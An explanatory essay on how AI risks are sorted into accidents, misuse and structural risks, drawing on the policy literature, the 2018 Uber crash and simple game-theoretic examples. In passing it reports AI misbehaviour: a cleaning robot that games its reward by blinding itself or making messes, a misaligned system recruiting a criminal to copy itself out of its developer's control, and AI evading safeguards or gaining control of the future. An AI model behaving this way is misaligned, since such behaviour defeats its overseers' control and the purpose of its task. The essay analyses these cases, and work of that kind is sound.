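# Accident, misuse and structural risks from AI: the three-way division and what it means for governance

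## What accident, misuse and structural risk mean

Writers on AI policy commonly sort the risks of AI into accidents, misuse and structural risks. Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in ways its makers and users did not intend. Misuse risk is the risk that a person uses an AI system to do harm. Structural risk comes from the incentives and relations among many actors, such as rival companies or states, and would remain even if any one actor or system changed. The division matters for policy because engineers can repair a faulty system and police can catch someone who uses AI to commit a crime, but neither can do much about an arms race.

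The usual example of an accident is a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits something. Nobody wanted the collision, so the useful question is what failed. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave an early technical account of such cases, in which a designer had an objective in mind but the system did something harmful and unexpected. They sorted these failures by the stage at which they arose. First, the designer may write down the wrong objective. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess, for example, might switch off its own vision. Second, the designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often, which leaves the system to extrapolate from a few samples. Third, the objective may be right, but the system may still act badly because it learned from poor data or meets conditions unlike those of its training. A car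 that misreads an unfamiliar junction probably belongs in this last group.

In misuse, the system may work perfectly. A fraudster uses a speech generator to clone a woman's voice from recordings, then phones her father in that voice to ask for money. The investigator wants to know who intended harm. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) expected attackers to use synthetic speech for impersonation. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) listed scams and fraud using AI-generated content among the well-documented harms, though they found little systematic data on how common or severe these are.

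Definitions of misuse differ on how bad the intent must be and on whose intent counts. Brundage and colleagues include every practice that aims to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, write of people using AI unethically and treat malice as only the clearest case. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, require a user who deliberately instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent, which excludes a developer who uses its own model to harm the public. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines misuse more broadly, as uses that violate laws and democratic values, and its examples include censorship and surveillance. A ministry that censors the press with AI, sincerely believing that it is keeping order,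 has misused AI by OpenAI's definition, but this is much less clear if misuse requires malice.

The standard example of structural risk involves nuclear deterrence. Two hostile states deter each other as long as each has a second-strike capability, meaning it could still retaliate after absorbing an attack. This capability depends on missiles and submarines that the enemy cannot reliably find. If AI made it much easier to collect and process the data that would reveal them, each government would have reason to fear losing its forces in a single attack. In a crisis, even a government with purely defensive aims would feel pressure to strike first. No AI system would have malfunctioned, nobody would obviously have misused one, and the war itself might not involve AI. An explanation of the war would have to show why striking first became attractive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer this case as an illustration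 and add that its plausibility remains to be seen.

### Risk, harm and proximate cause

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that an AI system is safe, takes nearly the same definitions from safety engineering. By these definitions, a risk can exist before any harm has occurred. Cloned-voice fraud already happens, and each case usually harms a few people. A nuclear first strike that AI helped to provoke has never happened, and nobody can estimate its probability well, but its severity would be enormous. Ranking the two by counting past cases would leave the risk of nuclear war unmeasured.

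Safety engineers use the word "accident" for an outcome. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies the study of past disasters to AI, groups accidents with losses and mishaps and contrasts them with hazards, the conditions in a system that could lead to them. Writers on AI policy instead use "accident" for a kind of cause, so they would call a self-driving car's crash an accident only if the driving system did something that nobody intended.

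The proximate cause of a harm is the last step in the causal chain before it, such as the software that misread the road, the fraudster on the telephone or the leader who ordered a nuclear strike. Each of these has earlier causes. The car's maker may have cut testing short to keep up with a competitor. The fraudster had easy-to-use tools; the security-industry association ASIS, in its account of the 2026 international report, quotes a passage that describes many of them as free or cheap, requiring no expertise and allowing anonymous use. The leader acted in a crisis that better surveillance had made more dangerous. AI is therefore at or near the end of the chain in the crash and the fraud, but well before the end in the nuclear case.

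Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that talk of accidents and misuse focuses attention on the last step, although the causal chain is often longer and offers more places to intervene. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, also separates proximate causes from underlying structural forces, and adds that those forces help determine how severe accidents and misuse are.

"Proximate" has a second sense in this literature. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, distinguishes proximate from structural safety partly by time. Its proximate risks are near-term, fairly tractable ones from systems already in use, and its structural risks are longer-term. Structural risks in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense can be near-term too, since companies already compete over AI.

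### Agency and structure

Social scientists distinguish agency, which is what a single actor does, from structure, which is the incentives and constraints that all the actors face. Zwetsloot and Dafoe took the term "structural risk" from this distinction, and they explain it by asking whether the danger would go away if one agent were changed. If the fraudster had no motive, or no access to the software, this fraud would not happen. If the car's engineers had more skill or patience, the crash would be less likely. But replacing one anxious general in the nuclear crisis would leave the danger about the same, because the missiles would still be easy to find and the next general would know it.

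They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. Sam Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), add a practical reason to focus on the slope. Many people might set off the avalanche, and anyone who tries to prevent it only by stopping those people has to stop every one of them.

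Clarke and Whittlestone also define a structural cause as an incentive that makes even competent, well-intentioned actors more likely to do something harmful. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes one such incentive inside AI companies. A developer that competes on capability, speed and market position also judges whether its own system is too risky to release. Safety staff may then come under pressure to narrow their tests or approve a release early, even if everyone at the company is competent and well-intentioned.

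Simple arithmetic shows how such pressure works in the nuclear case. Suppose a government believes with probability *p* that its rival is about to attack. If it waits, it loses nothing if no attack comes and *S* if one does, so its expected loss is *pS*. If it strikes first, it suffers a smaller but certain loss *F*. A government that only wants to minimise its expected loss will strike when *pS* > *F*, that is, when *p* > *F*/*S*. Suppose that *S* is 100 and that *F* is 80, because enough of the rival's forces would survive to hit back. The government then waits unless it is more than 80 per cent sure of an attack. If AI lets it find nearly all of the rival's launchers, *F* might fall to 20, and it would strike if it were just over 20 per cent sure. The rival can do the same calculation, which gives it reason to raise its own estimate of the chance that it will be attacked. The numbers are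 invented and the model leaves out diplomacy, error and conscience, but neither government in it acts from malice.

Competition and other structural pressures do not always increase risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that competitive behaviour that is rational for each actor does not guarantee the safest result for all of them, but it also names liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems as things that can change the outcome. For example, a car maker that loses customers after every crash has a structural reason to be careful.

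### How the terms developed

Accidents and misuse, the two older classes, developed in separate literatures. Amodei and colleagues set out the problem of accidents in 2016. Brundage and colleagues took up malicious use in February 2018 and distinguished it from safety research on unintended harm. They left out threats that arise between non-malicious actors, such as a race to the bottom on safety, although they called these real and urgent. On 11 February 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who had also co-written the 2018 report, described the split between misuse and accidents as a prevailing approach in an article for the website Lawfare, and proposed the structural perspective as a complement. By 2022 a legal paper, *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, could list all three classes in passing, with a footnote for each. Laboratories and governments now use variants. OpenAI's *Planning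 for AGI and beyond* refers to misuse, drastic accidents and societal disruption. Shah and colleagues' paper uses misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Bengio and colleagues' report uses malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, where "systemic" refers to the effects of widespread deployment on areas such as jobs and human autonomy.

### Where writers disagree

People who agree that all these harms are possible still disagree about how to sort them. One position is to sort by intent, meaning whether anybody wanted the bad outcome. Krueger (2023) attacked this approach in a post titled *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), and Steven Byrnes and Rob Bensinger defended a version of it in the comments. Bensinger granted that the terms might be poor but thought the concepts very natural. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy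 of risks to whole societies, sorts by deliberateness too, but also by whose actions lead to the risk and whether those actors are unified.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe, and later Kilian, add structure as a third category because harms with no culprit and no faulty system otherwise tend to be overlooked. Clarke and Whittlestone reply that structure is a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse, and that it is a mistake to treat the three categories as separate. The two pairs disagree less than this suggests, since Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wrote of a structural "perspective". Krueger rejects even the older division between accident and misuse, partly because "accident" suggests something unpredictable when the risk may have been obvious.

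Shah and colleagues group together risks that similar measures would reduce. They say that these groups overlap and do not cover every risk.

These positions differ on three questions, one of which is whether real cases fit the categories. Sorting by intent works best if it is reasonably clear in most incidents who wanted what. Clarke and Whittlestone expect cases to mix categories, and even Shah and colleagues describe one that does, in which a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's control.

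The distinction's usefulness to a regulator depends partly on whether the classes need different rules. It is useful if developers can reduce misuse by restricting access and reduce accidents by testing. It is less useful where one measure, such as an outside audit, would catch both.

Lawmakers and researchers may also be neglecting structural risk. Kilian considers research on it limited, except in strategic weapons and rapid social change. Shah and colleagues leave it out of their paper because each structural risk often needs its own response and a developer can do little about it alone. That is reasonable for a company's technical plan, but it doesn't show whether anyone else is working on these risks. In 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that social scientists, apart from some economists, had been slow to take an interest in AI.

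## The case for dividing risks by intent

Dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse sorts them by intent. Steven Byrnes put the distinction simply in the comments on Krueger's post: if an AI system kills everyone, the people who turned it on either wanted that to happen or did not. People can understand this question without knowing how the system works. Bensinger thought the distinction was even clearer for disasters short of extinction. If developers build a system that obeys them and use it to set up a worldwide dictatorship, they plainly intended the harm.

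Byrnes wanted to keep the distinction because newcomers often miss it. In his experience, people who hear about AI catastrophes assume a villain, since a villain with AI seems realistic and a system that acts against its makers' wishes sounds like science fiction. He wrote that people could still hold this assumption after his first 25 attempts to correct it. The word "accident" makes it clear to them that harm can happen without anyone wanting it. Krueger partly agreed. He thought the division had probably been a useful simplification when Amodei and colleagues used it to show that AI could do harm without a malicious user, but did not think it helped much in understanding the nature of the risk.

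Dividing risks by intent also separates those that involve a hostile person from those that do not, which matters because hostile people adapt to safeguards. A fraudster who loses access to one speech generator can look for another, whereas an unfamiliar junction will not change to defeat a software update that teaches a self-driving car to read it. Because a real attacker may try much harder than a tester, Shah and colleagues propose giving testers of safeguards against misuse extra advantages, such as full knowledge of those safeguards. For mistakes, where there is no adversary, they expect ordinary safety testing to work about as well as it does for human error. But a misaligned system may itself try to get round its safeguards, so there can be an adversary even when no person is hostile.

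Work on one of the two risks may also make the other worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue this about future AI agents with general intelligence in *Misalignment or misuse?*. They use "alignment" to mean making AI systems share our goals. A system that faithfully carries out a chemist's wishes might do the same for a terrorist. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although in principle alignment methods need not. If they are right, a government that funded "AI safety" without separating the two risks could reduce one and raise the other.

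### Accidents and the cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues defined accidents as harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that may result from the "poor design" of an AI system. The phrase "poor design" means that an accident in their sense can be somebody's fault. They described five research problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Negative side effects: a designer rewards the robot for moving a box across a room and specifies nothing else. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward gives it no reason to go round. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but cannot list everything else that the robot might damage.
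- Reward hacking: the robot finds a way to collect its reward without doing the job. Besides switching off its own vision so that it sees no mess, it might make new messes in order to clean them up. A designer might also notice that cleaner offices use more bleach and reward the robot for using it, in which case the robot could pour bleach down the drain.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone. Asking everyone in the office whether they have lost anything would settle the matter, but nobody has time to answer that for every object. The robot has to learn mostly from cheaper signals, such as whether the floor looks clean, and these are easier to satisfy by mistake or by trickery.
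- Safe exploration: a robot that learns by experiment has to try things whose results it does not know. It can safely try out different ways of mopping, but should not try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: a robot may work in a place unlike the one where it learned. Harsh chemicals that suited a factory floor could do a lot of harm in an office, and a robot that has never met a pet might try to wash one with soap. Machine-learning systems in this position are often confident as well as wrong, so they may give no warning.

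None of these cases involves ill will, and the remedy in each is technical. Amodei and colleagues expected such problems to matter more as systems became more autonomous, since a person can ignore a bad recommendation but may be unable to reverse what a machine has done in a factory. They listed "abuse", meaning attacks by a system under an adversary's control, as a separate topic for other researchers. Accidents with AI have since killed people. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars was in a fatal crash, which commentators at first blamed on its vision system.

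### The 2018 report on malicious use

Brundage and colleagues took up malicious use, which Amodei and colleagues had set aside. Their report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, and it covers both attacks on AI systems and attacks that use them.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) argued that several ordinary strengths of AI are also useful to attackers. Once trained, a system can often do a task more cheaply than a person, and extra copies can do more of it. In spear phishing, for example, an attacker writes to a particular victim while posing as a friend or colleague. This works better than sending everyone the same crude message, but somebody has to research each victim, which limits how many people an attacker can target. Automating the research lets an attacker tailor messages to many more people. AI can also let attackers stay anonymous and at a distance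 from their victims, which may make some people more willing to attack.

The report divides the threats into digital, physical and political ones, and illustrates them with short invented scenarios. In one digital scenario, an AI system works out from a woman's online profile that she likes model trains. She requests a brochure from a model train advertisement, the brochure infects her computer, and the attackers steal the password to the security robot she manages. In the main physical scenario, someone hides a bomb in a cleaning robot of the same make as a ministry's own, and the robot follows the ministry's robots inside. It sweeps corridors and collects litter until it recognises the finance minister, then drives towards her and explodes. In a political scenario, a government system for predicting unrest flags a man who has written angry posts and bought smoke bombs for a protest, and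 police come for him.

Unlike the robot that breaks the vase, the robot that kills the minister has no fault that would explain the death. Its cleaning, navigation and face recognition all work. The police in the scenario look for the person who sent it, and trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam where the buyer paid cash.

Dividing risks by intent clearly separates these two robots, but it also classes some technical failures as malicious. Brundage and colleagues describe an attacker who alters a few pixels in the image of a stop sign so that a self-driving car mistakes it for something else. The car misreads the sign, as it might in an accident, and a more robust vision system would help in either case. The division is still useful here because an engineer who knows the failure was intended can expect the attacker to try again with a different sign.

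When Brundage and colleagues wrote, they knew of no publicly documented cyberattack that used AI. The known examples came from security researchers, such as a team that automated tailored messages on Twitter and got many users to click on its links. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) noted that by then people were using language models to write malware and automate fraud, armed forces had apparently used autonomous weapons in battle, and the Chinese government was using AI surveillance in its persecution of the Uyghurs.

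### Three definitions of misuse

The scenarios above, except perhaps the last, leave little doubt about who meant harm. A government that arrests protesters may believe it is preventing a riot. Whether such a case counts as misuse depends on the definition, and at least three definitions are in use.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe require misuse to be unethical, while Shah and colleagues require the user to intend harm against the developer's wishes. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", and exclude accidents and incompetence. An employer who has AI read staff's private messages so as to spend less on managers may be acting unethically without aiming to harm anyone. That would be misuse under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition, but not clearly under Anderljung and Hazell's. Brundage and colleagues use the term more loosely still, referring in passing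 to algorithmic bias as an unintentional form of misuse.

Suppose a government buys a face-recognition system that a company built to track an ethnic minority, and uses it for that purpose. Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition, this is misuse if tracking the minority is unethical, whatever officials sincerely believe. Anderljung and Hazell also count such surveillance as misuse, with the treatment of the Uyghurs as their example. But their definition depends on what counts as "harmful", and the government would claim it was using the system to keep order. Anderljung and Hazell admit that the judgement depends on values and call misuse "an undeniably contentious and political concept". They therefore keep to cases that large parts of society would regard as harmful. This works for the persecution of a minority, but helps less with a city police force that scans crowds for wanted criminals.

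Brundage and colleagues use almost the same words as Anderljung and Hazell, but specify outcomes that are harmful from the victim's point of view. That wording removes the government's excuse. Taken literally, however, it also covers the arrest of a murderer police found using face recognition, because the arrest harms him.

On Shah and colleagues' definition, the surveillance is not misuse, because the company that built the system wanted its customer to use it this way. It is not misalignment or a mistake either, as the system did what its developer intended. Nor does it clearly meet their test for a structural risk, since one leader could end the programme with an order. Shah and colleagues accept that their four areas do not cover everything, so this is a gap rather than a contradiction. Oddly, the same treatment of the minority would be misuse if the government had built its programme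 on a general-purpose model whose developer forbids surveillance, because the classification depends on what the developer wants.

The other test case is a developer that uses its own model to seize power, for example by hacking its opponents and flooding an election with propaganda. No developer is known to have done this. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition of misuse clearly covers it, and so does Anderljung and Hazell's, unless one accepts the developer's opinion that its rule would be good for everybody. Shah and colleagues' definition excludes it, because a developer can't act against its own wishes. Their definition would cover a few employees taking over the model without the company's permission. It is unclear whether it would cover a chief executive who did so without telling the board, because either's wishes could count as the developer's.

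The narrow definition of misuse, which leaves out the developer, made practical sense for Shah and colleagues because they were planning what a developer should do. Their main defences against misuse are monitoring users, restricting access and protecting the model from theft, all of which the developer operates itself. Some of these would hinder a rogue employee, but none would stop a company whose leadership had agreed to use the model for harm. A legislature has less reason to adopt this definition, because it can make rules for developers as well as users.

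### Harms that intent does not place

In the seizure of power so far, the model has done what its user wanted. Bensinger considered a would-be dictator who fails to align his system, which then pursues its own goal and causes a disaster he never wanted. He classed this as an accident because the dictator's wishes make no difference if he cannot carry them out. This is reasonable, but it weakens one of the arguments for dividing risks by intent, because the label "accident" does not show that there was a hostile person to stop. "Intent" can refer either to whether someone had a bad aim or to whether someone wanted the actual outcome, and the two differ for a failed dictator.

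An essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, describes a case in which the two classes are inseparable. A businessman called Bob uses a misaligned AI system because it makes his business thrive, and in return the system gets control of the future. The harm requires both Bob's misuse and the system's misalignment. According to the essay, this is a natural way for things to go wrong in an economy, where people choose whatever option benefits them most.

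Harm that people foresee but do not want is also hard to classify by intent. Investigators of the Uber crash found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. They did not want anyone to die, so the crash was an accident by Byrnes's test, but it is hard to believe that they saw no danger in disabling a brake.

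Krueger asked whether "intend" meant seeking an outcome or merely being able to predict it, and insisted that "a known side-effect is not an accident." The Uber engineers are hard to classify under either definition. If intending an outcome means seeking it, they belong with the designers of the robot that breaks the vase, and a regulator might demand better vision software even though the car had detected its victim. If being able to predict the outcome is enough, they intended the death and belong with the assassin who hid a bomb in a robot.

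One commenter who defended the word "accident" against Krueger still described a case that fit neither accident nor misuse. Two countries each instruct a powerful AI system to win a war, accepting that bystanders will die, and together the systems kill everyone. Each system does the kind of thing its designers intended, and neither government need be a bad actor by the usual standards of war. The commenter concluded that accident and misuse are not a good dichotomy for extinction risk from AI.

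The division still covers every case if one class holds the harms that somebody wanted and the other holds all the rest, but the second class then becomes very large. It has to include harm from the lawful use of AI by millions of people, such as job losses and the erosion of privacy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that such harm can happen even if no system fails and nobody obviously misuses one. An employer who replaces three clerks with software has broken no law and may have made a sensible decision. If most employers do the same within a few years, many clerks will be unable to find work, although no employer intended this. Both founding texts set such effects aside. Brundage and colleagues excluded mass unemployment as an indirect threat, and Amodei and colleagues listed the economic and social consequences of AI as a separate topic, under policy.

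## The case for a structural category

Sorting harms by intent puts all unwanted harms into one class, from a vase broken by a cleaning robot to mass unemployment. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that policy-makers needed to separate harms that happen because a person or machine went wrong from those that happen because circumstances pushed sensible people towards a bad result.

They first argued that the older division focuses on the last step in the causal chain, which narrows the choice of remedies. The remedies that come to mind apply to that step: ethical guidelines for engineers and users, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for the culprits.

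A technology can also cause harm by changing people's incentives, even if it works as designed and nobody abuses it. It may make defensive preparations look offensive, so that a cautious state frightens its neighbours. Companies may come to believe that whoever comes first will take the whole market. It may let a firm profit from an early release while other people bear the risk.

If such pressures are strong enough, a policy aimed at one culprit or one engineer would barely reduce the risk, just as replacing one general would barely have reduced it in the nuclear crisis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore wanted policy-makers to use a structural perspective alongside the other two, and to work on norms and institutions that change many people's behaviour at once.

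Their historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. The European powers moved their armies by rail, on interlocking schedules. On one prominent interpretation, this meant that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. If it waited, it might face an army already in position. If it called up only some of its troops as a warning, it could upset the whole plan. The railways therefore gave leaders who mainly wanted to defend their countries, and who did not know what the others intended, a reason to mobilise early, even though the trains worked properly and nobody misused them.

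Historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. If one government wanted a war and used the crisis to start it, the timetables explain why events moved so fast better than they explain why war broke out, and a different government might have kept the peace. If most of the leaders were acting defensively, replacing one government would probably have made less difference. The example shows how a technology could help cause a war without misuse or malfunction, but it is weak evidence that this has actually happened.

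Their avalanche comparison also fits the outbreak of war in 1914. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand set off the crisis, as a skier might set off a slide, and better bodyguards might have saved him. But if alliances and mobilisation plans had already made war likely, as a steep slope makes a slide likely, another incident could have started one a year or two later.

### How AI could change incentives

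When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, nuclear deterrence was the most fully developed example of structural risk. AI might help a state track a rival's missiles and submarines, as well as the command systems its leaders would use to order a retaliation. Fear of losing the ability to retaliate is enough to create pressure to strike first, so the danger could rise even if the surveillance worked less well than both governments believed.

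This argument assumes that AI will help states find weapons more than it helps states hide them. If it improved decoys and concealment just as much, deterrence might not weaken. Zwetsloot and Dafoe relied on analysts' concerns, not on any measurement.

Computer networks raise a similar problem, which scholars call the cybersecurity dilemma. A state may break into a rival's networks to find out whether the rival is planning an attack. The rival cannot easily tell whether the intruders are spying or preparing an attack, so it may break into the first state's networks in return. In 2019 many analysts worried that AI would strengthen attackers more than defenders. If it did, states would have more reason to break in early and to escalate quickly in a crisis.

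The economic examples do not require an adversary. AI might give large companies an advantage if a product improves as its maker grows, for instance because more users supply more data. Customers who each sensibly choose the best product could then create a monopoly. AI might also lead one employer after another to prefer machines to workers. If personal data becomes easier to collect, share and sell, a shop that respects its customers' privacy may earn less than its competitors.

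In a nuclear or cyber crisis, one side's precautions make the other side less safe. Unemployment and monopoly can instead build up from separate decisions that each do little harm alone. All of these risks are structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, since replacing one general, employer or customer would change very little. Privacy is less clear, because governments gather much of the data without competing for customers, and one government that ended a surveillance programme could restore a good deal of privacy by itself. Government surveillance therefore looks more like misuse.

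### What happened in the Uber crash

Existing competition and institutions also affect how people build and use AI, so structural pressures may lie behind what looks like an ordinary accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example was the Uber self-driving test car that struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe traced the disabled emergency brake to rivalry with other companies and pressure from the new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects. Nine months later, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, published a more complicated account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

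The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was early enough to stop. But the driving system classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" before settling for a while on "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. It also did not account for pedestrians outside crossings. It did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

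Two separate braking systems might still have helped, one of which was part of Uber's own software. When this software detected an emergency that needed hard braking, it waited one second so that it could check for a false alarm and the human operator could take over. It did not alert her when that second began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not if it could only make it less severe. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and began a plan to slow down gradually.

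The other system came with the car, a Volvo, and switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems were incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and the brake unit could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

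Uber therefore gave technical reasons for both decisions, false alarms for one and interference for the other. The rivalry that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described could still have played a part, because a car that keeps braking for nothing looks bad beside a smoother one, but the NTSB did not attribute either decision to rivalry. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its radars to another frequency and kept Volvo's automatic braking on. This shows that Uber could solve the interference problem, but not why it had failed to do so earlier.

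Uber's decision to remove the second person from its test cars is better evidence of commercial pressure. Until the autumn of 2017, one operator watched the road while another took notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, and told investigators that this let it put more test cars on the road. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed someone who might have noticed a hazard. But Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people. Cruise was competing with Uber, so the market did not force every competitor to make Uber's choice.

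The operator in Tempe was streaming a television programme on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, both of which it attributed to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. It filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB also found that Arizona had not adequately overseen the testing.

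The operator's inattention was predictable. Research in air traffic control, aviation and industry has found that people are very poor at watching an automated system for rare failures. They tend to get worse as the system gets better, because they have fewer reasons to stay alert. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

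Prosecutors charged only the operator. In 2019 a county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The criminal case dealt only with the last step in the causal chain, much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe would have predicted. The NTSB, whose job is to prevent future crashes, addressed its recommendations to Uber, the state of Arizona, the federal road safety agency and the association of state motor vehicle administrators.

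A more attentive operator would probably have prevented this death. The NTSB calculated that an attentive one would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. Changing one operator's behavior would have done much less for the safety of the whole operation, since Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone. Changing Uber's practices, however, would have done a great deal. After the crash the company created a separate safety department, retrained its operators and installed cameras that sound a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds. The crash is therefore good evidence for looking beyond the person at the wheel, but weaker evidence of structural risk, which by definition no single company could have reduced.

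### Two invented examples

Reforming one company achieves much less if many others carry the same risk. Suppose that ten AI developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any given year, and that the chances are independent. These numbers are invented. The chance that all ten get through the year safely is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or 81.7 per cent, so the chance of at least one disaster is:

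1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3 per cent

If a regulator finds the worst-behaved employee at one developer, or even makes that developer perfectly safe, nine others remain:

1 − 0.98⁹ = 16.6 per cent

Suppose that the regulator instead imposes a rule that makes nobody perfectly safe but cuts each developer's chance to 0.2 per cent:

1 − 0.998¹⁰ = 2.0 per cent

Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 87 per cent with no reform, 84 per cent with one safe developer and 18 per cent with the general rule.

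The example assumes that the risk is evenly spread. If one reckless developer had a 15 per cent chance of disaster and the other nine had 0.4 per cent each, the total would be almost the same, at 18.0 per cent. Making the reckless one safe would cut it to 3.5 per cent, and a regulator would be right to look for a culprit. The example also assumes that the developers fail independently. If all ten relied on the same flawed method and would fail together, the yearly risk would be only 2 per cent, but making one of them safe would not reduce it.

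This arithmetic leaves open why developers would take such risks. A second invented example gives one reason. Two firms each choose whether to develop AI carefully or fast. The first number in each cell is Firm A's payoff and the second is Firm B's:

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Firm B is careful, Firm A gets 3 by being careful too and 4 by going fast. If Firm B goes fast, Firm A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by going fast. Firm A therefore does better by going fast whatever Firm B does, and the same is true of Firm B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms go fast and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful.

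Replacing one firm's chief executive does not solve the problem. A new head of Firm A who insisted on care would reduce the firm's payoff from 2 to 1 and raise Firm B's from 2 to 4. Her investors might soon replace her, or Firm B might take over the market. The payoffs also cover only the two firms. If fast development endangers the public, the outcome is worse than the table suggests, and neither firm has to bear the additional harm.

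Now suppose a regulator charges a penalty *f* to any firm that goes fast. A fast firm gets 4 − *f* if its rival is careful and 2 − *f* if its rival is fast. A careful firm still gets 3 and 1 respectively. Care is the better choice against a careful rival if 3 > 4 − *f*, and against a fast rival if 1 > 2 − *f*. Both conditions reduce to *f* > 1. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, a firm that went fast would get 2.5 instead of 3 against a careful rival, or 0.5 instead of 1 against a fast one. Both firms therefore choose care and get 3 each, and neither pays the penalty.

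The penalty has to apply to both firms. If only Firm A's government imposed one, Firm A would be careful and get a payoff of 1, while Firm B would go fast and get 4. Zwetsloot and Dafoe considered international competition harder to manage than domestic competition partly for this reason. A country has a legislature and courts that can bind all its companies, but no comparable authority can bind rival states.

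Not every competition has these payoffs. Suppose customers distrust a firm that cuts corners when its rival does not, so that the payoff from going fast alone is 2.5 instead of 4. Each firm then prefers to be careful if the other is careful and to go fast if the other goes fast. Two firms that trusted each other could both stay careful without any penalty, though suspicion could still push them both into going fast. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, saw his country's position on autonomous weapons similarly. He thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and the speed of their machines put American forces at a disadvantage. Reliable information about what the other side was doing might prevent a race if both sides really felt this way, but not if either secretly preferred to be the only one with such weapons.

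### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that small improvements in AI could add up to a permanent loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden takeover. Unlike a nuclear war or a disaster caused by a single developer, this catastrophe might have no recognisable beginning. Krueger, the critic of the division between accidents and misuse, co-wrote the paper.

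People influence these systems partly through explicit means such as voting and choosing what to buy. According to Kulveit and colleagues, they also have influence because the systems cannot function without them. A company has to offer conditions that its workers will accept. A government that depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers has a practical reason to keep them reasonably content, even if it cares little for their rights. If AI can do the work of all these people, that reason disappears.

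In the economy, AI would first replace workers and later take over many of the decisions that managers and investors make. People who had lost their wages would have less to spend, so businesses would have less reason to produce what those people wanted. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version of this process, in which more capable AI is used more widely and the people who lose their jobs as a result eventually cannot afford what they need to survive. The paper classifies the risk as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single agent causing a defining event.

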